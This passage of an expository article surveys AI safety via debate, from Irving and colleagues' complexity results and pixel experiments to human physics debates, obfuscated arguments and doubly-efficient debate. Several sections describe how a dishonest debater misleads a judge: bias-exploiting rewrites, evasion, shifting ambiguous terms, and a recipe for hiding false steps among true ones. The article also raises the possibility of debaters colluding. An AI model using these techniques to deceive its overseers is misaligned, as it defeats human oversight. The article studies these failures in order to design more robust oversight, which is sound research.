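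If training makes both debaters honest, they might forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to the first debater that starts lying again. Training a system to be as convincing as possible also seems close to training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and the debaters could collude on a consistent story.

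*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reduces these doubts to two questions. Does the assumption behind debate hold for statements that are not easy to check, and can people judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on persuasion. In its experiment, 369 people each read one debate between two language models about who was guilty in a detective story they had not read. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by making them longer, adding jargon, including fallacies or taking advantage of first impressions. The rewritten side was the one accusing the true culprit in half of these debates. Rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence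 interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

So people respond to style as well as substance, and training could reward a debater for using these tricks. The size of the effect is less informative, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the fallacy. The experiment therefore does not test Irving and colleagues' main defence against misleading statements, which is for the opponent to expose them and the judge to punish them.

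### From NP to PSPACE

To find what such a game could decide in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, and they give the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can decide the problems in P, which a program can solve in polynomial time. If one untrusted party supplies a proof, the judge can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. Each further move by an opponent or a defender adds a level. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

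| Moves | What the judge can settle about a question q | Class | Comparable form of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Imitating the judge's answers |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | One system rewarded by the judge |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | A claim and one reply |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, …) | ΣₙP | A game of n moves |
| Polynomially many | The same pattern, as long as needed | PSPACE | A game whose length grows with the question |

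A small game shows how a debate settles such a formula. The claimer asserts that there is an x such that for every y there is a z with

(x or y) and (y differs from z),

where each variable is 0 or 1. The claimer chooses x, the questioner chooses y, and the claimer chooses z. There are eight possible assignments, and the judge evaluates only the one that the players produce.

The claimer should choose x = 1, which makes "x or y" true whatever the questioner does. The claimer then picks z = 1 if the questioner picks y = 0, and z = 0 if the questioner picks y = 1. Either way, the judge finds both parts true. Only three of the eight assignments make the formula true, so the claimer has to play well. If it opens with x = 0, the questioner answers y = 0, which makes "x or y" false, and the claimer loses even though its claim is true.

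If x and y can each be 0 or 1, the claim "there is an x such that for every y, x = y" is false. The claimer has to choose x first, so the questioner can choose the other digit for y, and the judge rejects the claim because the two digits are unequal. With the order reversed, the claim becomes "for every y there is an x with x = y", which is true. The questioner now chooses first, and the claimer wins by copying that choice.

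With three variables, the judge could check the claimer's whole strategy, which has only two branches. With 60 variables, 30 of them the questioner's, a complete strategy has to cover 2³⁰ sequences of replies, more than a billion, but the debate takes only 60 moves and the judge still evaluates the formula once. A proof from one party is not enough because nobody knows a general way to write short proofs for formulas of this kind, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

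Counting works the same way. Suppose the claimer says that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It must also say how many lie in each half, perhaps 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. The second number is one too high, so the questioner picks the upper half. The claimer splits that range again, and at least one of the new counts must also be too high. After a few more splits, the claimer might have to say that 91 is prime. The judge only has to add two small numbers at each split and then notice that 91 is 7 times 13. For numbers of n binary digits, this takes about n splits, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

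They prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof takes a few lines because this is essentially the result of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, with the debaters making the machine's choices. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that debates of this length can't solve problems outside PSPACE. The single claimer in IP = PSPACE can also handle every problem in this class, but not once the computation includes human judgments.

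The theorem assumes that debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. In the three-variable game, anyone can see that x should be 1, but with 60 variables the right first move may depend on every move that could follow, and finding it could take an exponential search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that assuming unlimited computing power allows protocols in which an honest language model can win only by trying every possible solution, which no real model can do. Debaters with unlimited computing power also never face obfuscated arguments, which appeared in later debates between people.

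Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from it that the judge's limits need not limit the system. They also leave open the problem of randomness. If a debate is about a simulation with random noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable. Halving the simulation and inspecting one step would not reveal anything wrong.

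### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. OpenAI explained that the full image stood for information beyond human scale, and each revealed pixel stood for a point in a discussion. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few non-black pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six such pixels and 48.2% with four.

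Two debaters saw the whole image. One was honest, and the other argued for a wrong digit. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, up to four or six in all, and could not misreport a pixel. In the main version, each debater named its digit at the start, and the judge chose only between those two. The honest debater was credited with winning an image only if it beat all nine possible wrong digits. In a harder version, the liar did not commit to a digit and won whenever the judge's best guess out of all ten was wrong.

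| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment helped for the same reason as in the game with x = y. If the liar has committed to 9, the honest debater can look for the pixels that distinguish a 4 from a 9. A liar that is free to change its answer can wait to see which wrong digit the judge is leaning toward. The middle column is the fairer comparison with the judge alone, since the judge chooses among ten digits in both cases. There, debate raised the judge's accuracy by about 12 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

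Most of the lies that succeeded with six pixels were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, a 5 was easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, which kept an honest debater from showing the empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. A judge can thus make systematic mistakes when the rules prevent the honest side from presenting its best evidence.

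The experimenters did not train the debaters. The debaters chose each move by a tree search with 10,000 trial games and full access to the judge, so the results approximate best play and do not show whether a network would learn it. The experimenters also assigned the honest and dishonest roles, so they could not observe whether a debater left to choose would become honest. Random pixels are also a weak baseline. A single adviser who picks the pixels might have done as well as two debaters, but the experimenters did not make that comparison.

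Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play the game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could say anything and draw rectangles, but each could reveal only one pixel. The researchers ran no formal experiment, but in informal play they found lying extremely difficult. A liar who says that the cat's green eye is a blade of grass has to explain why there is no green just above or below it, and eventually the two sides disagree about the colour of a single pixel. They noted that success with cats and dogs would be little evidence of how debate would work on complex moral questions.

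### The image game with a consultant as the baseline

In 2026, researchers rebuilt the pixel game and added a comparison with consultancy, which the original lacked. They used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), each also in a "whitened" version without the simple statistical cues to an image's class. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In consultancy, one agent named a class and revealed the four cells that made the judge most confident in it. In debate, the claimer named a class, then the claimer and questioner each revealed two cells. The questioner chose its cells to lower the judge's confidence in the claimed class. The researchers used a computer to work out perfect play for both protocols.

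The main measure was how often the claimer or consultant named the true class. Each named whichever class would score best with the judge, regardless of whether it was true, so the measure shows how far the protocol rewards honesty.

Debate beat consultancy on all six sets of images when the judge was trained on random cells and then left unchanged, as in 2018. The table gives the results for agents at full strength taking turns one cell at a time. "Average over all choices" is the judge's result without agents, when it averages its opinion over every possible set of four cells.

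| Images | One random choice of cells | Average over all choices | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

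Debate was far ahead of consultancy, but it hardly improved on averaging and was sometimes worse. To find out why, the researchers varied the agents' strength by quantilization, which means choosing at random among the best k options, so a smaller k makes the agent stronger. The consultant became less honest as it got stronger, because it found rare sets of cells that fooled the judge into seeing the wrong class, while debate stayed roughly level. When claimer and questioner were equally strong, debate beat averaging by at most 2.9 points. The questioner seems to have helped mainly by keeping the claimer away from those misleading sets, not by bringing out information that the judge would otherwise have missed.

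Debate's advantage disappeared once the researchers trained the judge on the plays each protocol produced. When the judge could also see the claimed class, consultancy reached 94.4% on digits. Debate reached 93.4% to 94.1% when each side revealed its two cells together, but only about 88% to 89% when the sides alternated single cells. On whitened clothing, debate's largest lead was under one point. The trained judge mostly accepted the claim, but penalised it when the revealed cells showed it was false. Hiding which side had revealed each cell made little difference, so the judge hardly used the fact that two sides were competing.

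The researchers conclude that experiments should train the judge, since otherwise debate may do better only because it protects a naive judge from manipulation. They also advise training the judge on exactly the output the protocol needs. When the judge was trained only to score whether the claim was correct, claimers named the right class about 10% of the time in most runs, no better than chance, even as the judge's training error fell.

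Irving and colleagues had deliberately kept their judge fixed. Training a judge alongside the debaters requires the true answers, and oversight is supposed to work without them. A trained judge shows the best the protocol can achieve, while a fixed judge is closer to a person with biases that training cannot fully remove. The 2026 results on trained judges are therefore evidence against the idea that the contest between debaters adds much in this setting, but they do not show that protection from manipulation is worthless.

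Letting both debaters give the same answer caused a different problem. Under one scoring rule, the questioner also named a class at the start, and its reward depended on how much more the judge believed that class than the claimer's. If the claimer named the true class, the questioner's best choice was often to name it too. The reward was then always zero, so neither side had any reason to reveal useful cells. A judge that saw only the revealed cells classified 58% of digits correctly, slightly worse than with random cells, although the claimers named the right digit about 90% of the time.

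The researchers still recommend letting both debaters give the same answer. Outside multiple-choice tests, nobody can reliably measure whether two answers really differ, so a rule requiring different answers would be hard to enforce. To stop the questioner from guaranteeing a draw in advance, they have it name its class only after all the cells are visible. It then has to choose cells that might make some rival class win. With this rule, the same kind of judge classified 81% to 88% of digits correctly.

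These results may depend on the images. A few random cells of a digit contain a lot of information, so averaging is hard to beat. A few random lines of a book, however, would rarely answer a question about its plot. The agents also had no way to argue. When the researchers let them attach a one-bit symbol to each cell, accuracy hardly changed, and the symbols mostly repeated the claim.

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, had already tested verbal debates about images. Two models that could see a picture answered a question, and only when their answers differed did they debate, each defending its own answer before a language model that could not see the picture. Across three sets of questions, the weakest of the four debating models was right on 30.7% of its disputed questions by itself. The judge was right on 46.5% of them after consulting that model and on 59.3%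 after a debate. The strongest model was right on 55.0% of its disputed questions by itself, and the judge was right on 59.9% after consulting it and on 60.5% after a debate.

Much of the weakest model's gain probably comes from the judge hearing a second, usually better model, which consultancy does not provide. The comparison is stricter for the strongest model, where debate beat consultancy by only 0.6 points. Debating only disagreements saves effort, but if both models make the same mistake, there is no debate and the judge hears no objection.

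## Debates between people on physics problems, and arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The pixel games did not involve verbal argument about something the judge does not understand. Language models were still too weak for such arguments in 2019, so a team at OpenAI had people play the debaters. During 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues fixed a series of defects in the debate rules, but eventually found one they could not fix.

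Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), compare the problem to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays for answers according to how good they look, the physicist has no incentive to get them right. Rules that led the layperson to reward correct answers might also work for training an AI system that knows more physics than any person. If nobody can find such rules for people, training by debate will probably be difficult too.

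### Two experts and a layperson

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge knew that exactly one of them was honest, but not which. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

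The team wanted questions that the debaters understood well and that attentive judges often got wrong. It dropped a question about slinkies because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could explain the toy's behavior, although videos showed it clearly. The trials left out questions whose answers an expert knows only from observation.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and crowd workers read the transcripts. The workers rushed, so the team tried better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team then stopped making statistical comparisons with baselines. It reasoned that honesty should have an obvious advantage under good rules, and that setting a high target would let it find out sooner whether this was true. This sped up the work,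 but the published results are mostly examples of how debates fail, with no measured success rates.

Crowd workers later returned as judges, after a screening test. They had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them. By August 2020, Barnes was looking for people skilled at argument and deception to play the dishonest side (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). They would argue against trained honest debaters, a job for which OpenAI offered $30 an hour. The judges would have five minutes for the final round.

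### Evasion, misleading claims and loops

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater could avoid answering directly. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "density varying" meant and replied with a new question. The judge soon lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

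The team responded with structured rounds. Both debaters write at the same time, each giving two to four claims for their position in no more than 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or contest it, and the next round is about one contested objection. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Because both debaters write at the same time, neither can dictate how the problem is broken down. In earlier debates, the dishonest side had often broken it down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true.

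That trick can still work within a single round. If every claim is true but together they suggest something false, the honest debater has no false claim to attack. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano therefore add another question to every argument: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can choose that question for the next round and explain there why the claims are misleading.

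The debaters also argue about which answer is better, because some claims are not clearly true or false. For example, "the king of France is bald" is awkward to judge because France has no king, and an answer that points this out is better than a plain yes or no. Barnes told Filan (2021), the host of a podcast on AI safety, that this change has a drawback because a debater can now argue that choosing its answer would do good in the world. Barnes recalled a team in an American student debate that argued the judges should favour its answer because doing so would make debating seem more fun, which would benefit students.

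Somebody also has to choose which objection to pursue. When two physicists accuse each other of a mistake, the judge can only guess which mistake is real, while the debaters may know. The team considered letting a randomly selected debater choose. But a dishonest debater could then raise the same question every time they were selected, and the debate might never reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

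To prevent such loops, the rules require a debater to give up a small part of its score to choose the next topic. The debate ends if neither debater wants to do this, and if both do, one is picked at random. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is gives up points a few times, exposes the mistake and wins back more than it lost. A dishonest debater who attacks a correct argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

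### Scoring a debater who says 98%

Sometimes the honest answer is a probability. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever put more probability on the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100, so training debaters to win would teach them to be overconfident.

Barnes and Christiano use a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best expected score for stating its real probability. Their rule compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two debaters gave to the actual outcome. When the claim is true, the honest debater loses

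ln(0.9999/0.98) ≈ 0.02 points.

When the claim is false, it gains

ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 5.3 points.

Over 100 such claims, the honest debater loses a total of about 2 points on the 98 true ones and gains a total of about 10.6 on the two false ones. It comes out ahead if training rewards the expected score rather than the number of wins.

Answers can also depend on one another. An honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true, but not know which one is false. Giving each a probability of 50% would suggest that both might well be true. The rules therefore let the debater say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance if A is true.

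### Questioning a copy that has not heard the rest

Narrow rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem, because 250 characters are rarely enough to define an unfamiliar concept. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, more of it is now under water, but this does not make the water spill over. If it means the ice together with the air inside, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the step being challenged.

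The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of a debater saved at the moment it made a statement. The honest debater might ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning avoids the attack. The honest debater then attacks the step from displacement to spilling if the copy answers "only the ice", or the claim that the displacement increases if it answers "ice and air".

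The copy could also answer at random, but the honest debater can ask several fresh copies the same question and show the judge two contradictory answers. The 2019 rules allowed around ten tries. If each answer is a coin toss, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater quotes.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It says that two are "between 5 and 10", so the other three would be 2, 3 and 5. If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, and the total counts 5 twice. A saved copy of the debater answers that "between" means more than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits, so the claim of two primes is false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

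Experimenters can't save a copy of a person, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the round where the term first appeared and continue from there. This works only if both sides act in good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In the other, each debater has a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement. In an early version, the questioner's teammate had to guess which of two answers came from the opponent's teammate, and a correct guess won the debate for the questioner. A reader of the 2020 post pointed out that a debater with less than an even chance of winning could demand this test to improve their odds, because a blind guess is right half the time.

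Language models can have real saved copies, but training with them may be unstable. A dishonest debater wants all its copies to give the same answer without the opponent being able to predict it, but the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it. The researchers suspect that this game has no equilibrium, so training might never converge.

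### How saved copies extend debate to NEXP

Without saved copies, debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a machine with enough memory to hold one transcript can search through all possible ones. Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). In this larger class, every correct "yes" has a proof, which may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

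Suppose a computation has 2ⁿ steps, and its state at each step is too large for the judge to read. In the blockchain disputes, each side posts a hash that commits it to one exact state. In a debate between people, a debater can post only a short description, which many different states may fit. After a few rounds, the dishonest debater's description of the midpoint may fit some states that follow from the start and others that lead to the claimed end, but none that do both. The honest debater then can't tell which half to challenge without asking an exponential number of questions.

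Saved copies solve this by working like a hash. The honest debater asks copies from the start of the debate for single bits, such as the seventh bit of the state at step 1,000. Those copies have no information about the later debate, so their most common answers amount to one fixed table of all the states. The table is too large to write down, but if it ends in a wrong result, it must contain a wrong step. The honest debater finds that step by bisection and shows the judge the few bits involved. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits, the honest debater shows that the earlier copies answered differently. The table can also hold an exponentially long proof, which is how the method reaches NEXP.

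The extra power comes from limiting what a player knows, as in the games with private conversations that Feige and Kilian studied. The argument also assumes that the honest debater can predict what the saved copies will say. Barnes told Filan that this should hold if both debaters are copies of one model and share its internal activations. The honest debater must also find one wrong step in an exponentially long table, which takes unlimited computing power. In the physics debates, the honest side sometimes couldn't find the wrong step even in an argument a person had made up.

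### A flaw that neither side can locate

Barnes found such an argument while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had the higher pressure and would squirt further. Barnes knew that, without friction, the two had to squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine, but couldn't say which step of the Bernoulli argument was wrong. The rules treated an argument as correct unless the opponent could show a flaw, so the false answer stood.

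In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the few false steps are hidden among so many true ones that a random search is unlikely to find them.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself, and the honest debater says yes. A quick test shows, without finding a factor, that the number is not prime. The debater proves in two steps that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never mistakes a prime for a composite number.

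The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X, and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. It chooses X so that both debaters think each claim is about equally likely to be the false one. Suppose both claims are about the smaller of the two primes, so that exactly one is false. That prime has at most 1,024 binary digits, so anyone who could always tell which claim was false could find the prime by splitting the range about 1,024 times. The honest debater can't factor the number, and can only reply that one of the claims must be wrong because the primality test is right. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the two steps in the honest proof must be wrong, though it is hard to say which.

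The two arguments still look alike as the debate breaks them into smaller steps. All the steps the judge checks in the honest argument are true, and so are nearly all those in the dishonest one. A false step appears only if somebody happens to find the factor.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, checking a single step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The last column of the table assumes the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false step.

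| Steps checked, none found false | Chance that the checks would have found the false step | Judge's new probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 950 | 95% | 95.2% |

So the judge has to check 950 of the 1,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, which is almost as much work as reading everything. If the conclusion could be false only when at least ten steps were false, about 260 checks would give the same chance of finding one of them. If at least 100 steps had to be false, 29 checks would be enough. Barnes and Christiano therefore think that random checking can still support robust arguments, which stay correct unless they contain many errors.

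The rule against loops now hurts the honest side. The honest debater loses part of its score each time it guesses which half contains the flaw, and it rarely finds the flaw, which would win back those points. If it stops guessing, the debate ends and the judge still can't tell the two kinds of argument apart.

### How to build such an argument

In Barnes and Christiano's general recipe, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must be strong enough to support the answer if assumed true. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both statements in the same way.

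In formal logic the recipe works exactly. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a statement that is true with probability one half as far as either debater can tell. The dishonest debater claims (1) A, and (2) if A then F. If A is false, (1) is false. If A is true, (2) is false, because A is true and F is not. To defend (1), the debater picks another uncertain statement B and claims

(1.1) if B then A,

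(1.2) if (1.1) then A.

To defend (2), it picks an uncertain statement C and claims

(2.1) if C then (2),

(2.2) if (2.1) then (2).

Exactly one of these four claims is false, and the debaters can't tell which:

| A | Second unknown | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |

Each further level doubles the number of claims, and one of them is still false. Ten levels produce 1,024 claims, as many as in the earlier example, but here even an expert questioner has to guess at every split.

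Physics claims do not split so neatly, but Barnes and Christiano report that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They published argument trees about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of each tree, they could not tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by checking every node.

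They also drew parts of two honest argument trees for comparison, and these looked much the same. Each had around 30 nodes, with less than half of the tree drawn. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. In another honest argument, about icebergs, the honest side would probably have lost if the judge had looked at one node, because the argument's author had not thought hard enough about how to support that node.

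The evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had built a number of such arguments, looked them over and found them convincing enough to move on to other work, but that the finding was "really not very solid". A reader of the post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. A failed attempt to reproduce the problem would not rule it out, because people may be bad at inventing such arguments while models trained to win debates could become very good at it.

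### What debaters with limited computing power can settle

Barnes and Christiano now think it was too optimistic to hope, on theoretical grounds, that debaters could move through an exponentially large argument and show the judge only the part that mattered. They conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only claims in the class MA.

In the complexity class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur, Merlin has unlimited computing power and sends a single proof, which Arthur checks in polynomial time using coin tosses. The class contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Its connection with debate is clearest when every step of the argument must be true. If the questioner has no idea where the flaw is, coin tosses could choose the branches just as well. That leaves one claimer and a judge who makes random checks. These checks are reliable only if the argument is short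 or robust.

Barnes told Filan that the connection is less clear for arguments in which only one of several alternative parts has to hold. The proofs had become "a bit of a headache", and Barnes was not sure they were all correct. The MA limit is therefore best read as an analogy that fits the failures in the trials. It also applies only where the debaters can't locate flaws. Barnes and Christiano leave open whether debaters can reliably locate flaws in some restricted class of arguments.

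One reader suggested that both debaters first write out their whole argument in language the judge understands, then quote from each other's text, so that the honest debater could always point to a contradiction or an unsupported sentence. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate might run in practice, but only when the argument is short enough to write down, which again limits it to problems in MA. With enough computing power to check every step, the complicated rules are unnecessary, because the debaters can write out their proofs in full and a model trained to imitate a human judge can read them.

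That would still be useful, because a model could check a million steps and so let people oversee arguments far too large for them to read. But the arguments would have to be small compared with the computation that goes into training, and Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions do not have arguments that small or that robust.

A cautious judge could reject every long argument that might have a hidden flaw. This would preserve soundness, because false claims would lose, but true claims that need a long argument would lose too, so the protocol would no longer be complete. Later protocols try to keep both properties, either by limiting how much work the honest side must do or by allowing only arguments that still hold despite small errors.

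Iterated amplification has the same problem. In this method, a person splits a task into parts and gives them to an AI model, and a new model then learns to imitate the two working together. If the split includes questions that the model can't answer, the final result may be wrong. In the discussion of the post, one of its authors said that people can't always tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

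### When a questioner's silence counts as evidence

If the questioner finds no flaw, this is stronger evidence that the argument is sound the more likely the questioner was to find a flaw if there was one. If that probability is f, finding no flaw multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 1/(1 − f). Even odds become ten to one if f is 90%, but hardly change if f is 0.1%, as when the questioner checks one of 1,000 steps at random.

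In the RSA example, the honest side can tell the judge that the proof of the primality test is fairly short, so an expert should be able to find any mistake in it, while nobody expects an expert to factor a 2,048-digit binary number. The failure to find a flaw is then evidence for the honest argument but almost no evidence for the dishonest one. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano do not think their own example would defeat a debate. A reader also asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof, and that objection seems right for a proof this short.

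Obfuscation is a threat only when the judge has no good estimate of f. The debaters may not know f themselves, or they may know it but be unable to explain to the judge how. Barnes and Christiano mention mathematical proofs that experts accepted for years before anyone found the mistake, so even trained readers can overestimate their chance of noticing a flaw.

Another reader proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The authors agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater might be relying on a feeling, acquired from many physics problems, about which approaches lead to a mess. Barnes told Filan that an argument about forces could look suspicious in a mechanics problem because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics neither Barnes nor most judges would have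 any idea which approaches were reasonable.

A different objection was that people disagree mostly because they start from different assumptions, so comparing proofs step by step would not reconcile them. That is a good reason not to expect the debaters to persuade each other, but they don't have to, because their rewards depend on the judge. The judge's own assumptions will decide the points that no argument can settle.

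### What experts know but cannot argue for

Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't write, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Experts use concepts that make the reasoning short, and they trust those concepts because they have worked before. An argument without them may be so long and unfamiliar that even the experts can't spot a mistake in it.

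The trials support this on a small scale. The team had to drop the slinky question because everyone knew the answer but nobody could explain it. In the pipes debate, Barnes had a good reason to reject the conclusion, but that reason did not help locate the error. A judge who weighed the two arguments as wholes might have preferred the one about perpetual motion. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on such overall impressions, because they expected judgments about small claims to work better in fields that the judge does not understand.

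A trained model may have much more of this kind of knowledge. It might prefer one approach to a problem because that approach worked across millions of training examples. In principle, it could defend this preference in a debate by stating how well the approach did on each half of the examples, then on each quarter, and so on. But as Barnes pointed out to Filan, a model does not remember its results on particular examples, so neither debater would know which half to challenge. Barnes was still somewhat hopeful, because debate rewards models for explaining themselves. Training might therefore make their reasoning easier to put into words than that of people, who have had less need to keep track of how they reach conclusions.

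The team proposed imitative generalisation as a remedy, which checks what a model has learned from data before any debate begins. Suppose people who know nothing about dog breeds have to label photographs. The method searches for written instructions that help them match the known labels and seem plausible to them. An instruction to call every dog in the snow a husky might fit the training photographs, but people would find it less plausible than one about pointed ears and thick grey fur. Debaters could then cite the approved instructions instead of arguing from the data each time. For a large neural network, the instructions would have to contain everything the network has learned, in a form that people can understand and a computer can search efficiently. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work.

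## Protocols that spare the honest side and the judge: doubly-efficient debate and its successors

After the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust debaters with limited computing power only on arguments that are short enough to write out or that hold up despite many errors. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider arguments that can be written out and set two goals for a debate that checks them. The honest debater should need little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments should also stay the same however long the argument is. A protocol that meets both goals is "doubly efficient", for the honest debater and for the judge.

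### When every judgment has one right answer

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a task as a program of T steps, written in ordinary language, in which some steps require human judgment. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The program searches the literature, excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, keeps only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and combines the results statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgment, so that step queries the human-judgment oracle.

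If people always give the same answer to the same question, a single-step challenge, which the paper calls cross-examination, is enough. The claimer writes out all T steps, including the answer it expects a person to give wherever the program asks for one. The questioner names one step as wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person at most one question. If the claim is true, every step is right, so the questioner has no error to point out. If it is false, at least one step must be wrong, and the questioner can find it by running the program itself.

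The honest side's work is on the order of T log T. The logarithm comes from keeping track of where in the record each step reads and writes, since each location takes about 20 bits to specify when there are a million steps. The judge's time is on the order of l log T, where l is the length of one question to a person. A second version uses bisection, so the claimer never has to post the whole record. The judge then reads about log T snapshots of the program's memory, which is quick only if the memory is small.

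The theorem also covers tasks in which the claimer first has to find a solution. For example, a researcher might ask only whether caffeine helps, leaving the claimer to propose a plan, justify each part of it and carry it out. The theorem limits the computation the honest side needs to defend a good plan once it has one, but not the computation it needs to find one.

After training, the two models still debate, but no person takes part. The user accepts the claimer's answer unless the questioner objects.

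### When people disagree

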